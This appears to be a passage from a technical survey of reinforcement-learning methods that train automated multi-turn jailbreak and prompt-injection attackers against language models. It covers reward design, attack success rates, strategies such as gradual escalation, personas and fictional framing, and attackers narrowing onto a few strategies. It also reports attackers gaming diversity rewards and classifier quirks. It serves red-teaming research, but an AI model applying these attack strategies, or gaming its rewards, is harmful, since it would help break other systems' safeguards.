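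Suppose a group has 32 conversations, 16 starting with opening A and 16 with opening B. Neither opening gets a harmful response by itself, but eight of the A conversations eventually succeed and none of the B conversations do. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Opening A therefore averages +0.58 and opening B −0.58, so A becomes more likely even though its benefit only appeared several turns later. A trained attacker learns to plan in the sense that training favours openings that tend to lead to success later, so it doesn't have to simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing one.

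If all 32 conversations for a goal fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. An attack that works once in 1,000 conversations has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a group of 32. An attacker therefore needs to succeed occasionally before it can improve, which is a good reason to start with a model that doesn't refuse to attack and to practise on a weak target.

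### What the objective pays for

DialTree, the method of Guo and colleagues, trains the attacker $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(g, y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(g,y)$ is the reward for conversation $y$ about goal $g$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker has drifted from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

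The first term encourages exploration only indirectly. The attacker picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes tries something unusual, and the reward reinforces whatever works. But the hundredth success with one strategy gets the same reward as the first success with another.

The second term pulls in two directions. It discourages the attacker from abandoning the variety of the starting model, but also from moving towards strategies that the starting model rarely used. In theory, the best attacker under this objective is

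$$\pi^*(y \mid g) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid g) \, e^{r(g,y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, all successful conversations get the same boost, so they keep their original proportions. If the starting model's successes were 90% gradual escalation and 10% personas, the ideal trained attacker would keep that split.

In practice, the penalty is too small to enforce this. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. If an attacker kept only the persona attacks, which make up a tenth of the starting model's successes, its penalty would rise by $0.001 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.0023. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point in its success rate would offset that. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) attributes the narrowing of trained attackers to rewards that count only success.

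### Branching at every turn

Ordinary GRPO samples separate conversations, which may differ from the first message onwards. DialTree grows them as a tree, so that many share a history and differ only in what the attacker did next. The attacker is Llama 3.1 8B, which Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned on 397 curated conversations. It practises on Llama 3.2 1B, whose weights stay fixed, unlike the defenders that GPT-Red trained against. For each goal, training goes as follows:

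- The attacker writes four alternative messages, each with its own private reasoning, and the target replies to each.
- A classifier checks the replies for harm. A branch that has succeeded stops growing.
- The program discards branches in which the attacker left out its reasoning or its message, and branches that a second classifier judges to have drifted off topic. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random.
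- The attacker writes four continuations of each remaining branch, and the cycle repeats for up to five turns.
- Every surviving path counts as one conversation with a reward of 1 or 0, and at most 32 of them form the group for the update.

A full tree with four branches at each of five turns would have $4^5$ = 1,024 complete paths. The group holds 32, or about 3% of them. The limit also saves computation by reducing the number of attacker messages from 1,364 for the full tree to at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340.

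Even the full tree's 1,024 paths would cover less than their number suggests, because the four branches are samples from the same attacker and may all use the same strategy in different words. The cut to 32 is also random, so it doesn't favor the most promising branches. The tree is mainly useful for comparing alternatives. If two paths share their first three turns and only one succeeds, the difference must come from the later turns or from chance.

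Training on whole conversations can make the attacker forget its output format. DialTree's attacker has to mark where its reasoning ends and its message begins. When a conversation fails, it gets a negative advantage, and the update makes everything in it less likely, including these markers. About 60% of the conversations early in training had a negative advantage. Without a correction, nearly all conversations became malformed within 40 training steps, and the reward fell to almost zero. Guo and colleagues solved this by exempting the markers from the update whenever a conversation had a negative advantage.

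### How much did training add?

Guo and colleagues turned the tree off for the final tests. The attacker had one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 goals, and an attack counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave a reply the maximum harm score. GPT-4o was not part of the training reward, so the attacker could less easily score well by exploiting quirks of the training classifier. That classifier did have quirks, since it flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one benchmark.

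The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 85.3% across ten targets, 25.9 points above the best baseline. The later version, which Guo and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, adds Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b as targets. It reports a lower mean ASR of 81.5% but a larger lead of 44.2 points over the best baseline.

DialTree's lead grew because the baselines did worse. The best baseline averaged about 59% in the October version. In the later version, none of the original six averages more than 38.5% on the same ten targets, while DialTree's mean on them is unchanged. The later version allows each method only one attempt per goal, which probably explains most of the drop.

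The October comparison also left out Crescendo and X-Teaming. X-Teaming is now included and is the best baseline, with a mean of 37.3% under a one-attempt limit, which is harsh for a method designed to try many plans. With five attempts on four targets, X-Teaming reached 78.9%, still below the 85.1% DialTree reached with one. Crescendo is still missing, which matters because it beat X-Teaming on GPT-4o under the tighter budget in MT-JailBench.

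These comparisons also mix the effect of training with differences between attacker models and prompts. It is more informative to compare DialTree's attacker with earlier or simpler versions of itself. Averaging the published results over the original ten targets gives:

| Attacker in Guo and colleagues' tests | Mean ASR on ten targets |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 43.9% |
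| Reinforcement learning without a tree, 200 goals | 68.8% |
| Two branches per turn, 200 goals | 77.3% |
| Four branches per turn, 500 goals | 85.3% |

Reinforcement learning without the tree added about 25 points, and the tree added another 8.6. Guo and colleagues put the tree's contribution at 9.8 points, averaged over three of the targets. The gains were largest on models against which the starting attacker rarely succeeded. On Claude 4 Sonnet, the starting attacker succeeded on 1.5% of goals with one attempt and 4% with five. The fully trained attacker reached 71% with one attempt, a gap too large for extra attempts to explain.

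The tree's contribution is less certain. When Guo and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation on the five original closed models ranged from 3 to 11 points. Each row in the table appears to come from a single run, so a difference of 8.6 points could be partly luck. All ten targets faced the same attacker, so the consistent gain across them is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

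Pruning had a larger effect. Without the format and topic filters, the mean ASR on three targets fell from 76.2% to 51.2%, slightly below the attacker's 53.2% before reinforcement learning. Branching alone therefore did not help, probably because malformed and irrelevant conversations swamped the useful ones.

### Turns and delayed rewards

The trained attacker usually needs more than one message. The share of conversations with a maximally harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then levelled off. If these are separate rates for each turn, as the description suggests, the rise doesn't come simply from adding up more attempts. It still doesn't show that the earlier turns weakened the target, because training over five turns puts little pressure on the attacker to make its most direct request in the first.

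Guo and colleagues also trained attackers with different turn limits. ASR rose as the limit increased from one turn to five, then declined slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end is too sparse for long conversations. With more turns, each decision is less closely tied to the outcome, so training takes more samples to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker a reward at every turn instead. A message that gets the target to comply earns a high reward, and one that triggers a refusal earns almost nothing, whatever happens later. This makes it easier to identify the useful messages. But the attacker may learn too little from a refusal that reveals how to proceed, or from a harmless opening that only helps three turns later.

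### Did DialTree explore?

Guo and colleagues read the attacker's dialogues and found pretexting (inventing a legitimate reason for the request), gradual escalation and mixing languages. They use these examples as evidence that DialTree discovers new strategies.

These strategies are new only in that they didn't appear in the fine-tuning conversations. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers had published the year before, relies entirely on gradual escalation. Prompted attackers already used personas and cover stories, and garak could already translate its prompts. The attacker's base model had also been pretrained on a large amount of text, so reinforcement learning may have made existing strategies more frequent instead of creating new ones.

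Reading dialogues can show that a strategy occurs, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often each strategy occurs, how many distinct sequences the attacker uses, or what share of any stated set the attacker covers.

SelfBLEU measures diversity in wording, with lower scores meaning more varied text. It fell from 0.554 with one branch per turn to 0.221 with two and 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight. Branching therefore made the text more varied, with the most variety at four branches. But these scores describe practice conversations from the first 100 training steps, not the finished attacker, and conversations that are worded differently can still use the same strategy.

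Guo and colleagues also note that diversity and ASR rose together as the number of branches increased from one to four, and infer that a more diverse attacker finds more weaknesses. That inference is based on three settings. More branches also give the update better comparisons between messages, which could raise ASR even if diversity had no effect.

The training target also limits exploration. DialTree's training rewards only attacks that work on a 1B model, so it doesn't encourage a search for weaknesses that only larger models have. DialTree's success on Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4 shows that they share many of the small model's weaknesses, or at least that similar conversations work against them. These results don't measure weaknesses that the small model lacks, such as those that depend on following a long, complicated instruction.

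Testing directly whether reinforcement learning broadens an attacker's search would take fairly few resources. Researchers could freeze the trained attacker, have it attack the same goals as Crescendo and X-Teaming with equal budgets, and label the strategy at every turn of the successful conversations. They could then count the strategy sequences that only DialTree found. Until somebody does this, there is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes an attacker more successful but little evidence that it makes the search broader.

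### Choosing an approach, then the words

In August 2025, Belaire and colleagues tried a different way to link early decisions to later rewards, splitting the attacker into two policies. The high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation and picks a guide for the next message, such as a persona to adopt. The low-level policy reads the guide and the conversation, but not the goal, and writes the message one token at a time.

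Each level has a critic, a separate model that estimates future reward. The high-level critic estimates the reward a guide will eventually lead to, so a guide can score well without an immediate result. DialTree has no critic and relies on comparisons within a group.

The low-level policy also gets a reward for each token. Let $\mathcal{G}(a)$ be the score for the whole message $a$, which goes up with the harmfulness of the reply and with the message's similarity to the guide, and goes down with the harmfulness of the message itself. The basic credit for token $i$ is

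$$r_i = \mathcal{G}(a) - \mathcal{G}(a \text{ without token } i)$$

If blanking out a word lowers the score by 0.2, that word gets a credit of 0.2. Sometimes either of two words is enough to keep the score up, so removing only one changes nothing. The method therefore also blanks out pairs of the tokens that the harm classifier attends to most, and averages the results.

As the formulas are written, the classifier rescores the target's old reply next to the shortened message, without the target replying again. A token can therefore earn credit for changing the classifier's score even if the target would have given the same reply without it.

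Belaire and colleagues trained the attacker against an 8B model and tested it on HarmBench goals, with the target seeing the full conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 62.5% within five messages and 97.0% within 30, compared with 23.8% and 82.5% for the best baseline, an extension of Rainbow Teaming. The attacker transferred well to Llama 3.1 70B (89.1% within 30 messages) but less well to GPT-4o, where it reached 43.5%, or 55.0% when a language model polished the guides.

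The 97.0% success rate over 30 messages is weak evidence of long-range planning, because an attacker that kept starting afresh could do about as well. If each block of five messages had an independent 62.5% chance of success, at least one of six blocks would succeed 99.7% of the time. The comparison with the baselines is also less demanding than DialTree's, because a conversation counts as a success if any reply is toxic, and the same kind of classifier appears to be used for both the training reward and the final scoring.

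Removing the guides cut the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B from 97.0% to 35.0%, so the attacker depended heavily on being told what approach to take. But increasing the number of available guides improved its reward only slightly. The high-level policy chooses from ten guides that people wrote, so it can learn when to use each approach and in what order, but it can't add new ones.

These tests also support the complaint about withholding the conversation from the target. Seeing the history made the target considerably harder to attack, at least for attackers that hadn't learned to use that history. When the target saw only the latest message, the ASR within five messages rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. For WildTeaming, a baseline that recombines tactics from real users' jailbreaks, it rose from 10.3% to 65.0%.

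### Writing every message in advance

DialTree and the hierarchical attacker both read each reply before writing the next message. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an attacker to write the entire series of messages from the goal alone, before the target replies to any of them. During training, a program sends the messages to a practice target in order, and a model grades only the last reply.

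Feng and colleagues had two reasons for this. An attacker that responds to the target has to learn what to do after every possible reply, whereas a fixed plan reduces the search to the messages alone. Reacting can also lead an attacker astray. If the target answers a slightly different and harmless question, the attacker may follow up on that answer and end up in a pleasant conversation about something else. They call this intent drift, and designed the reward to prevent it:

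$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \text{Alignment} \cdot (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail})$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the goal is to get hacking instructions, but the target instead gives a thorough account of the legal consequences. If that reply scores 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, the reward is 0.05. A reply with real instructions might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.77. Because alignment multiplies the other two scores, a detailed answer to the wrong question still earns a low reward.

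The choice of reward strongly affected what the attacker learned. In a smaller experiment, removing the alignment score reduced the mean ASR from 67.5% to 50.4% under a strict judge, even though the targets refused less often. When the reward only required the target not to refuse, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, which were never refused but produced no real successes.

The main version of SEMA uses Llama 3.1 8B as both attacker and practice target. It first fine-tunes the attacker on its own plans, so that it stops refusing and follows the format, then applies GRPO with groups of 28 plans. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, so training does not penalize the attacker for drifting from its starting point. They report that separate training runs can settle on quite different schemes, such as a fictional frame or a series of factual questions. This suggests that running the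 training several times may cover more strategies than sampling one attacker for longer.

With one attempt per goal, SEMA's mean ASR on three targets was 80.1% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 75.0% on 159 goals from HarmBench. HarmBench is the better test because SEMA had trained on 80% of AdvBench. On the same HarmBench goals, Crescendo reached 40.9% and X-Teaming 37.3%. But the absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. With a stricter judge, SEMA's mean on HarmBench was about 49% and Crescendo's about 28%.

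More turns helped up to a point, as with DialTree. In a test with a smaller attacker (3B parameters), a limit of seven turns worked best and ten did worse. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small model couldn't write ten good messages in a row. Total message length followed the same pattern, so some of the benefit of extra turns may come from extra text.

### Does the attacker need to see the replies?

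SEMA's results show that an attacker can succeed often without adapting during the conversation. Each SEMA plan is a fixed script, like those in a template library, but SEMA writes a new one for every goal. This fits Franco's finding that much of the advantage over old wrappers came from using a new framing for each request.

The scripts also often work on a different target model. Of the SEMA scripts for HarmBench that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, 87.6% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, whose replies along the way must often have been different. Scripts that work on one model probably include many of the easier goals, which raises the figure. Even so, such a high rate would be hard to explain if success usually depended on responding to the exact words of the previous reply.

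But SEMA does learn from feedback, before the attack rather than during it. With 416 training goals, 28 plans per goal and three passes through the data, it gets up to about 35,000 graded practice conversations. SEMA therefore isn't evidence that the attack corpora described earlier, which nobody had tuned this way, reach the same multi-turn failures.

The comparison with Crescendo and X-Teaming can't show how useful adaptation is, because neither attack could adapt in the final test. Feng and colleagues ran Crescendo against GPT-4.1-mini and X-Teaming against GPT-4o, then replayed the attack messages from those conversations on every target. The other models therefore received messages that had been adapted to a different model's replies. Replaying on unfamiliar targets can't explain SEMA's whole lead, because SEMA also beat Crescendo on GPT-4.1-mini, by 79.8% to 47.8%, and X-Teaming on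 GPT-4o, by 76.7% to 42.1%. But SEMA's attacker was trained and the others were prompted, so training could account for the difference.

DialTree is a closer match because it is also a trained 8B attacker and the two papers share four targets. Both sets of figures are for HarmBench goals with one attempt per goal.

| Target | DialTree (sees replies) | SEMA (doesn't) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.0% | 79.8% |
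| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.5% | 39.0% |

DialTree leads by 9 to 15 points, but that gap doesn't measure the value of seeing replies, because the two papers use different judges and different subsets of goals. DialTree also counts an attack as successful if any of the five replies is harmful enough, whereas SEMA counts only the last reply. On gpt-oss-20b, SEMA used a 7B attacker from another model family. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

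Adaptation may matter more against robust targets. On gpt-oss-20b, the hardest target in Feng and colleagues' tests, SEMA and Crescendo tied at 15.1% on HarmBench under the strict judge, even though Crescendo's messages came from conversations with a different model. A fixed script cannot recover from an unexpected refusal, and robust models refuse more often. Franco's results are consistent with this, since feedback raised the success rate much more on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8.

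Sampling several scripts can partly make up for not seeing the replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded on 96.8% of the HarmBench goals with five attempts and 99.7% with 20. A tester who can start unlimited conversations may therefore not need an adaptive attacker, but reading the replies is more useful to an attacker whose account gets blocked after a few refusals.

A proper test would train two attackers from the same base model, with the same reward, goals and number of practice conversations, but hide the replies from one of them. The tools for this now exist. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a follow-up to SEMA, trains an attacker that reads each reply and decides whether to continue or stop, without a judge to signal success. Comparing success at several message limits would show whether the attacker that reads replies achieves goals the other misses or only achieves the same goals in fewer messages.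 Researchers would also have to compare the two attackers' strategies to find out whether reading replies lets an attacker cover more of the attack space.

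## Do trained attackers keep exploring or settle on a few strategies?

In mode collapse, a trained attacker settles on a few strategies that earn reward. Rewarding the attacker only for success encourages this, because repeating a strategy that works earns as much reward as finding a new one and is less likely to fail.

Suppose an attacker starts out using two strategies equally often. Strategy A succeeds 60% of the time and strategy B 40%. In each round of training, the attacker imitates its successes from the round before. If $p$ is A's current share of the attacks, and $a$ and $b$ are the two success rates, A's next share is

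$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The ratio of A attacks to B attacks therefore grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 every round.

| Round | Share using A | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

After ten rounds, the attacker has raised its success rate by less than 10 percentage points and has almost stopped using strategy B, which still works 40% of the time. If a developer then trains the target to resist strategy A completely, the attacker's success rate drops below 1%, even though B works as well as before.

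GRPO uses a different update but shifts the policy in the same direction. It also makes recovery slow, because B, with a share of 1.7%, would appear in only about a quarter of groups of 16.

### How much narrowing do researchers find?

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found the mildest loss of diversity. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they used GRPO to train an 8B model on a range of goals taken from garak, and its success rate on those goals rose from 34% to 85%. Its successful attacks were slightly less diverse, by embedding similarity, than those of the same model before training. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

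The set-up probably kept this attacker from settling on a few strategies. Each instruction gave it a specific version of the goal and a way to disguise the request, both from lists that a larger model had written. The attacks tended to follow these suggestions, so much of their variety came from the instructions. When the researchers instead trained on a single goal, with a garak detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often.

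In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a 14B attacker the goal but no strategies, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The defender was a smaller model that was also learning. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals it hadn't trained on. Tava measured the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, so that differences in topic wouldn't inflate the result, and divided it by the distance before training.

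After 24 updates, three separate runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical or fictional framing grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, but the runs differed. In the final update, its share was 79% in one run and 32% in another. SEMA's runs had diverged in a similar way.

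Some of the measured loss of spread comes from length, because the attacks became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the retained spread to 68–72%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that diversity had fallen, which may exaggerate the result. The strategy labels come from the same embedding model as the distances, so they aren't independent evidence. The results also cover only single-message attacks.

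### Where does the narrowing start?

In a follow-up experiment, Tava compared the original set-up with one where the defender never changed and another where the attacker learned at half the speed.

| Set-up | Spread kept after 12 updates | Spread kept after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 89% | 55% | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 50% | 52% | 67% |
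| Defender learns, attacker at half speed | 100% | 71% | 53% |

A learning defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The slower attacker kept more of its spread partly because it had learned less, with only 16% of its attacks succeeding after 12 updates. Each set-up ran only once, and chance clearly affects the results. The spreads of the first two set-ups already differed by 16 points at the second update, although the set-ups were identical until the third.

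Much as in the example with two strategies, a modest advantage was enough for one pattern to make up most of the attacks. By the end of the run with a learning defender, 83% to 88% of the attacks in each round shared their first four words. Attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks overall were at all 72 updates, including the first. An attacker that imitates its successes will therefore start to narrow its range of attacks immediately. This fits Tava's explanation that attackers narrow because the reward counts only success, but Tava did not test this by changing the reward.

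Two common measures would have missed this narrowing. The overlap in three-word sequences between attacks on the same goal hardly changed in any of the set-ups, so a wording score like SelfBLEU might have shown none. In one of the earlier runs, attacks within each strategy category grew more alike while the mix of categories became more balanced, which would have looked like an improvement on a grid of strategies.

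A tester who can make several attempts per goal may do better with attackers saved at different points in training than with the final one alone. After eight updates against a learning defender, at least one of the attacker's eight attempts succeeded on 24 of the 26 goals, and its spread was still about 10% above the starting level. After 16 more updates, it succeeded on all 26, but its spread had halved.

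### Does it happen in conversations too?

There is less evidence on multi-turn attackers. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the diversity of nine existing attack methods, six of them multi-turn, after removing the topic from the embeddings. SEMA, whose reward measures only the quality of the harmful answer, was the least diverse of the multi-turn methods. Its diversity score on HarmBench was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for Crescendo and 0.29 for X-Teaming, which both rely on prompting.

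But training doesn't always produce a low diversity score. TROJail, another trained multi-turn attacker, scored 0.37, the highest of the existing methods. On Claude Opus 4.6, it achieved 15.1% of goals in ten attempts, compared with 24.5% for SEMA. The comparison doesn't include DialTree. It also has no scores for TROJail or SEMA before training, so it can't show how much variety either one lost.

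### Rewarding attacks for being different

One remedy is to add a novelty term to the reward, as a method called curiosity-driven red-teaming did in 2024. Its attacker also chose what to ask for, so the diversity of its attacks mixed new topics with new ways of attacking, as Song and colleagues point out.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2024) addresses this by splitting the work into two stages. One generates a varied set of goals, and the other trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. The attacker writes a series of attacks and earns extra reward for making each one different from those before it. On indirect prompt injection, this raised diversity nearly to the level of one-shot prompting, so the reward seems to have restored most of the diversity lost in training but not added any beyond that.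 Attackers trained without the reward gained no diversity from writing a series, even when their prompts asked for variety.

Attackers can easily exploit rewards for diversity. RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker from 2025, received extra reward for attacks that shared few words or had distant embeddings. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that RL-Hammer's developers reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy.

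Embedding distance is a weak guard against repeated strategies, partly because it depends so heavily on topic. In *CoFiBreak*'s measurements with one embedding model, pairs of prompts with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with only 0.35 for pairs with the same strategy but different goals.

Other methods reward randomness in the attacker's choice of words. *PISmith* (2026) trains a prompt-injection attacker this way, but the bonus shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough, just as the pull towards one strategy becomes strong. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that GRPO tends to collapse the attacker's diversity. Two recent techniques for preserving randomness did not solve the problem, probably because an attacker can vary its words unpredictably while making the same argument every time.

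Padmakumar and colleagues tried penalizing attacks that resembled a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacker became more diverse than the untrained model and more successful on unfamiliar goals, with a small loss on familiar ones. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. The researchers lacked the computing budget to test whether different settings would have prevented the collapse. Because the reference set is fixed, an attacker could also avoid the penalty by finding one unusual attack and repeating it.

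### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE closes that loophole with a running dictionary of strategies. It trains an attacker on indirect prompt injection as follows:

- A language model reads each successful attack and describes how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
- An algorithm reduces the descriptions to a smaller set of building blocks, so that one attack can combine several of them. This set is the dictionary.
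- When the attacker writes a new attack, another model grades how completely the dictionary explains it, from 0 to 1.
- At regular intervals, the system rebuilds the dictionary, adding poorly explained attacks and keeping the old entries.

The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

where success is 0 or 1 and $E$ is the grade. A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns no bonus, one that it half explains earns 0.5, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is. Because the dictionary keeps growing, a new strategy stops paying once the attacker has used it for a while. Keeping the old entries stops the attacker from cycling back to them.

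He and colleagues used the same grading to test RL-Hammer and PISmith for collapse. For each attacker, they built a dictionary from everything it had found so far and graded how well the dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a method none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker kept finding useful strategies, its grade should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 with one target model and 0.35 with another. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two intervals. PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60 and 0.77.

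These grades measure coverage only of attacks that imitate the format of chat messages. They also depend on how well the dictionary summarizes the attacks. PISmith's grade fell even though its collection only grew and so can't have lost strategies. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have crowded out rarer ones when the algorithm built the dictionary. Some of the apparent collapse could therefore come from the measurement.

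A more practical test is whether the attacks help a developer defend an agent. He and colleagues trained two models on each attacker's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or imitation of correct behaviour. They tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The last four columns give the highest success rate among the three attacks.

| Source of training attacks | Tasks broken while red-teaming Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B after RL | Qwen3-4B after imitation | Llama 3.1 8B after RL | Llama 3.1 8B after imitation |
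|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but its attacks made worse training material in three of the four comparisons. Only one of those differences is large, at eight tasks out of 40. The other two are one and two tasks. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent, and it also broke the most tasks, so rewarding variety didn't reduce its success. The three collections differ in size and sampling as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

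CoFiBreak brings a similar reward to multi-turn attacks. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of conversation scripts, and a judge labels the strategies in every turn from a fixed list. The main part of the strategy reward for script $i$ is

$$-\sum_k p_{i,k} \ln \bar{p}_k$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is strategy $k$'s share of the labels in that script and $\bar{p}_k$ is its average share across the successful scripts in the group. A script that relies on a strategy with a 50% share scores 0.7, and one that relies on a strategy with a 5% share scores 3.0. A second reward favours differences in content after the topic has been removed. Only scripts that work well enough qualify for either.

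Song and colleagues then counted strategies with a separate list of 397, so the attacker couldn't score well just by fitting the list used in training. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks, as ecologists do when samples differ in size. CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA on three frontier models. On Claude Opus 4.6, it also achieved 52.8% of the HarmBench goals within ten attempts, compared with 24.5% for SEMA. But SEMA did better on GPT-5 mini with goals from AdvBench.

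In a test on 30 goals, removing the requirement that an attack work raised the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut first-attempt success from 67% to 41%. Roughly doubling the weight of the diversity reward reduced success within five attempts from 93% to 73%. Without a diversity reward, the attacks were clearly less varied, which is more direct evidence than Tava's that the choice of reward causes the narrowing.

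CoFiBreak can't reward a strategy that isn't on its training list. It also counts how often each strategy occurs in a conversation but not when, so two scripts that use the same strategies in opposite orders get the same strategy score. PIPETTE can add new strategies to its dictionary, but it writes single injected texts. Neither method rewards an attacker for finding a new sequence of turns.

A simpler option is to change which strategies the attacker reads. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker that looks up strategies that worked earlier in training. It began to rely on a few dominant ones. Adding a random selection of strategies alongside the best ones made the prompts more diverse and raised the success rate.

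### Training against many targets

Training against varied targets can also favor using several strategies, but only if the attacker can tell the targets apart. Suppose strategy A works 60% of the time on one target and 10% on another, while B works 40% and 50% of the time. An attacker that can't tell which target it faces averages 35% with A and 45% with B, so training will push it towards B alone. An attacker that can recognize the target will use A on the first and B on the second, and average 55%.

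According to *PISmith*, RL-Hammer trains against a weak target and a strong one together, mainly so that successes aren't too rare at the start. An attack that beats the strong target will usually beat the weak one too, so this training does little to push the attacker toward a second strategy.

GPT-Red can recognize its targets because it tests drafts on them before submitting an attack. In the self-play training that Wallace and colleagues describe, each round starts with a task, a defender, a place to plant text and a forbidden goal. The attacker gets a reward if its final text achieves the goal without breaking the rules on what it may edit. The defender gets a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training updates both models, so a strategy that worked earlier may stop working.

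In OpenAI's training curves, the attacker's success rate dips when the defender learns to resist a strategy, then recovers as the attacker finds another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared later. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was accumulating skills and not just cycling through them.

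In preliminary experiments, self-play with a single defender often failed to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker also made collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against unfamiliar defenders. Both findings fit Tava's, where a single learning defender only delayed this narrowing. But Tava's defender learned from at most 96 examples per round, so one that adapts faster might delay it longer.

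Wallace and colleagues therefore trained against many defenders, particularly ones that resist different kinds of attack. In one experiment, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which Wallace and colleagues take as evidence that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and tailor its strategy.

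Tailoring is a plausible explanation for the failed transfers, but GPT-Red often sees the defender's word probabilities, so it could instead be fitting the wording of one strategy to each model. Some attacks may also fail on a second try against the same defender, and replaying them there would show this. Labelling the strategies would show whether they differ between defenders. It would also help to train an attacker on a single defender and replay its attacks against others, since they might transfer just as badly.

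Even if GPT-Red uses different strategies for different defenders, it could still use only one against each. A developer who wants to fix a particular agent needs to know how many ways there are to break it. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity across attempts in the same training environment, but they judged it by "qualitative inspection" and give no count of strategies or measure of spread. They also found that GPT-Red follows examples and high-level guidance about which strategy to use, so testers who already know of a strategy could ask for it even if GPT-Red seldom chooses it by itself.

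## How much do automated attackers still depend on human material?

Several remedies for narrowing give the attacker a list of strategies or score it against one, and people have to write that list. People also choose the goals, the judge and the rules of access, even when the attacker writes every message itself. Each of these choices makes some attacks more likely and rules others out.

Guo and colleagues say that DialTree, the tree-based training method, explores "without manually curated data". Before reinforcement learning, however, they trained its attacker on 397 example conversations. They generated these by prompting another language model, Zephyr-7B, to play both attacker and target, following a procedure from an earlier paper. The claim is fair if it means that nobody wrote the attacks by hand. But they also describe the conversations as curated, and the attacker needed them, because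 without this stage it frequently refused to write attacks.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the attacker tries, so the starting examples influence which strategies it reinforces first, but they need not limit it permanently. Guo and colleagues list ten patterns in the trained attacker's dialogues that they say go beyond the 397 starting examples, such as expressing disappointment to pressure the target. But they don't report how often each pattern already occurred in those examples.

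### Limits set by goals, judges and rules

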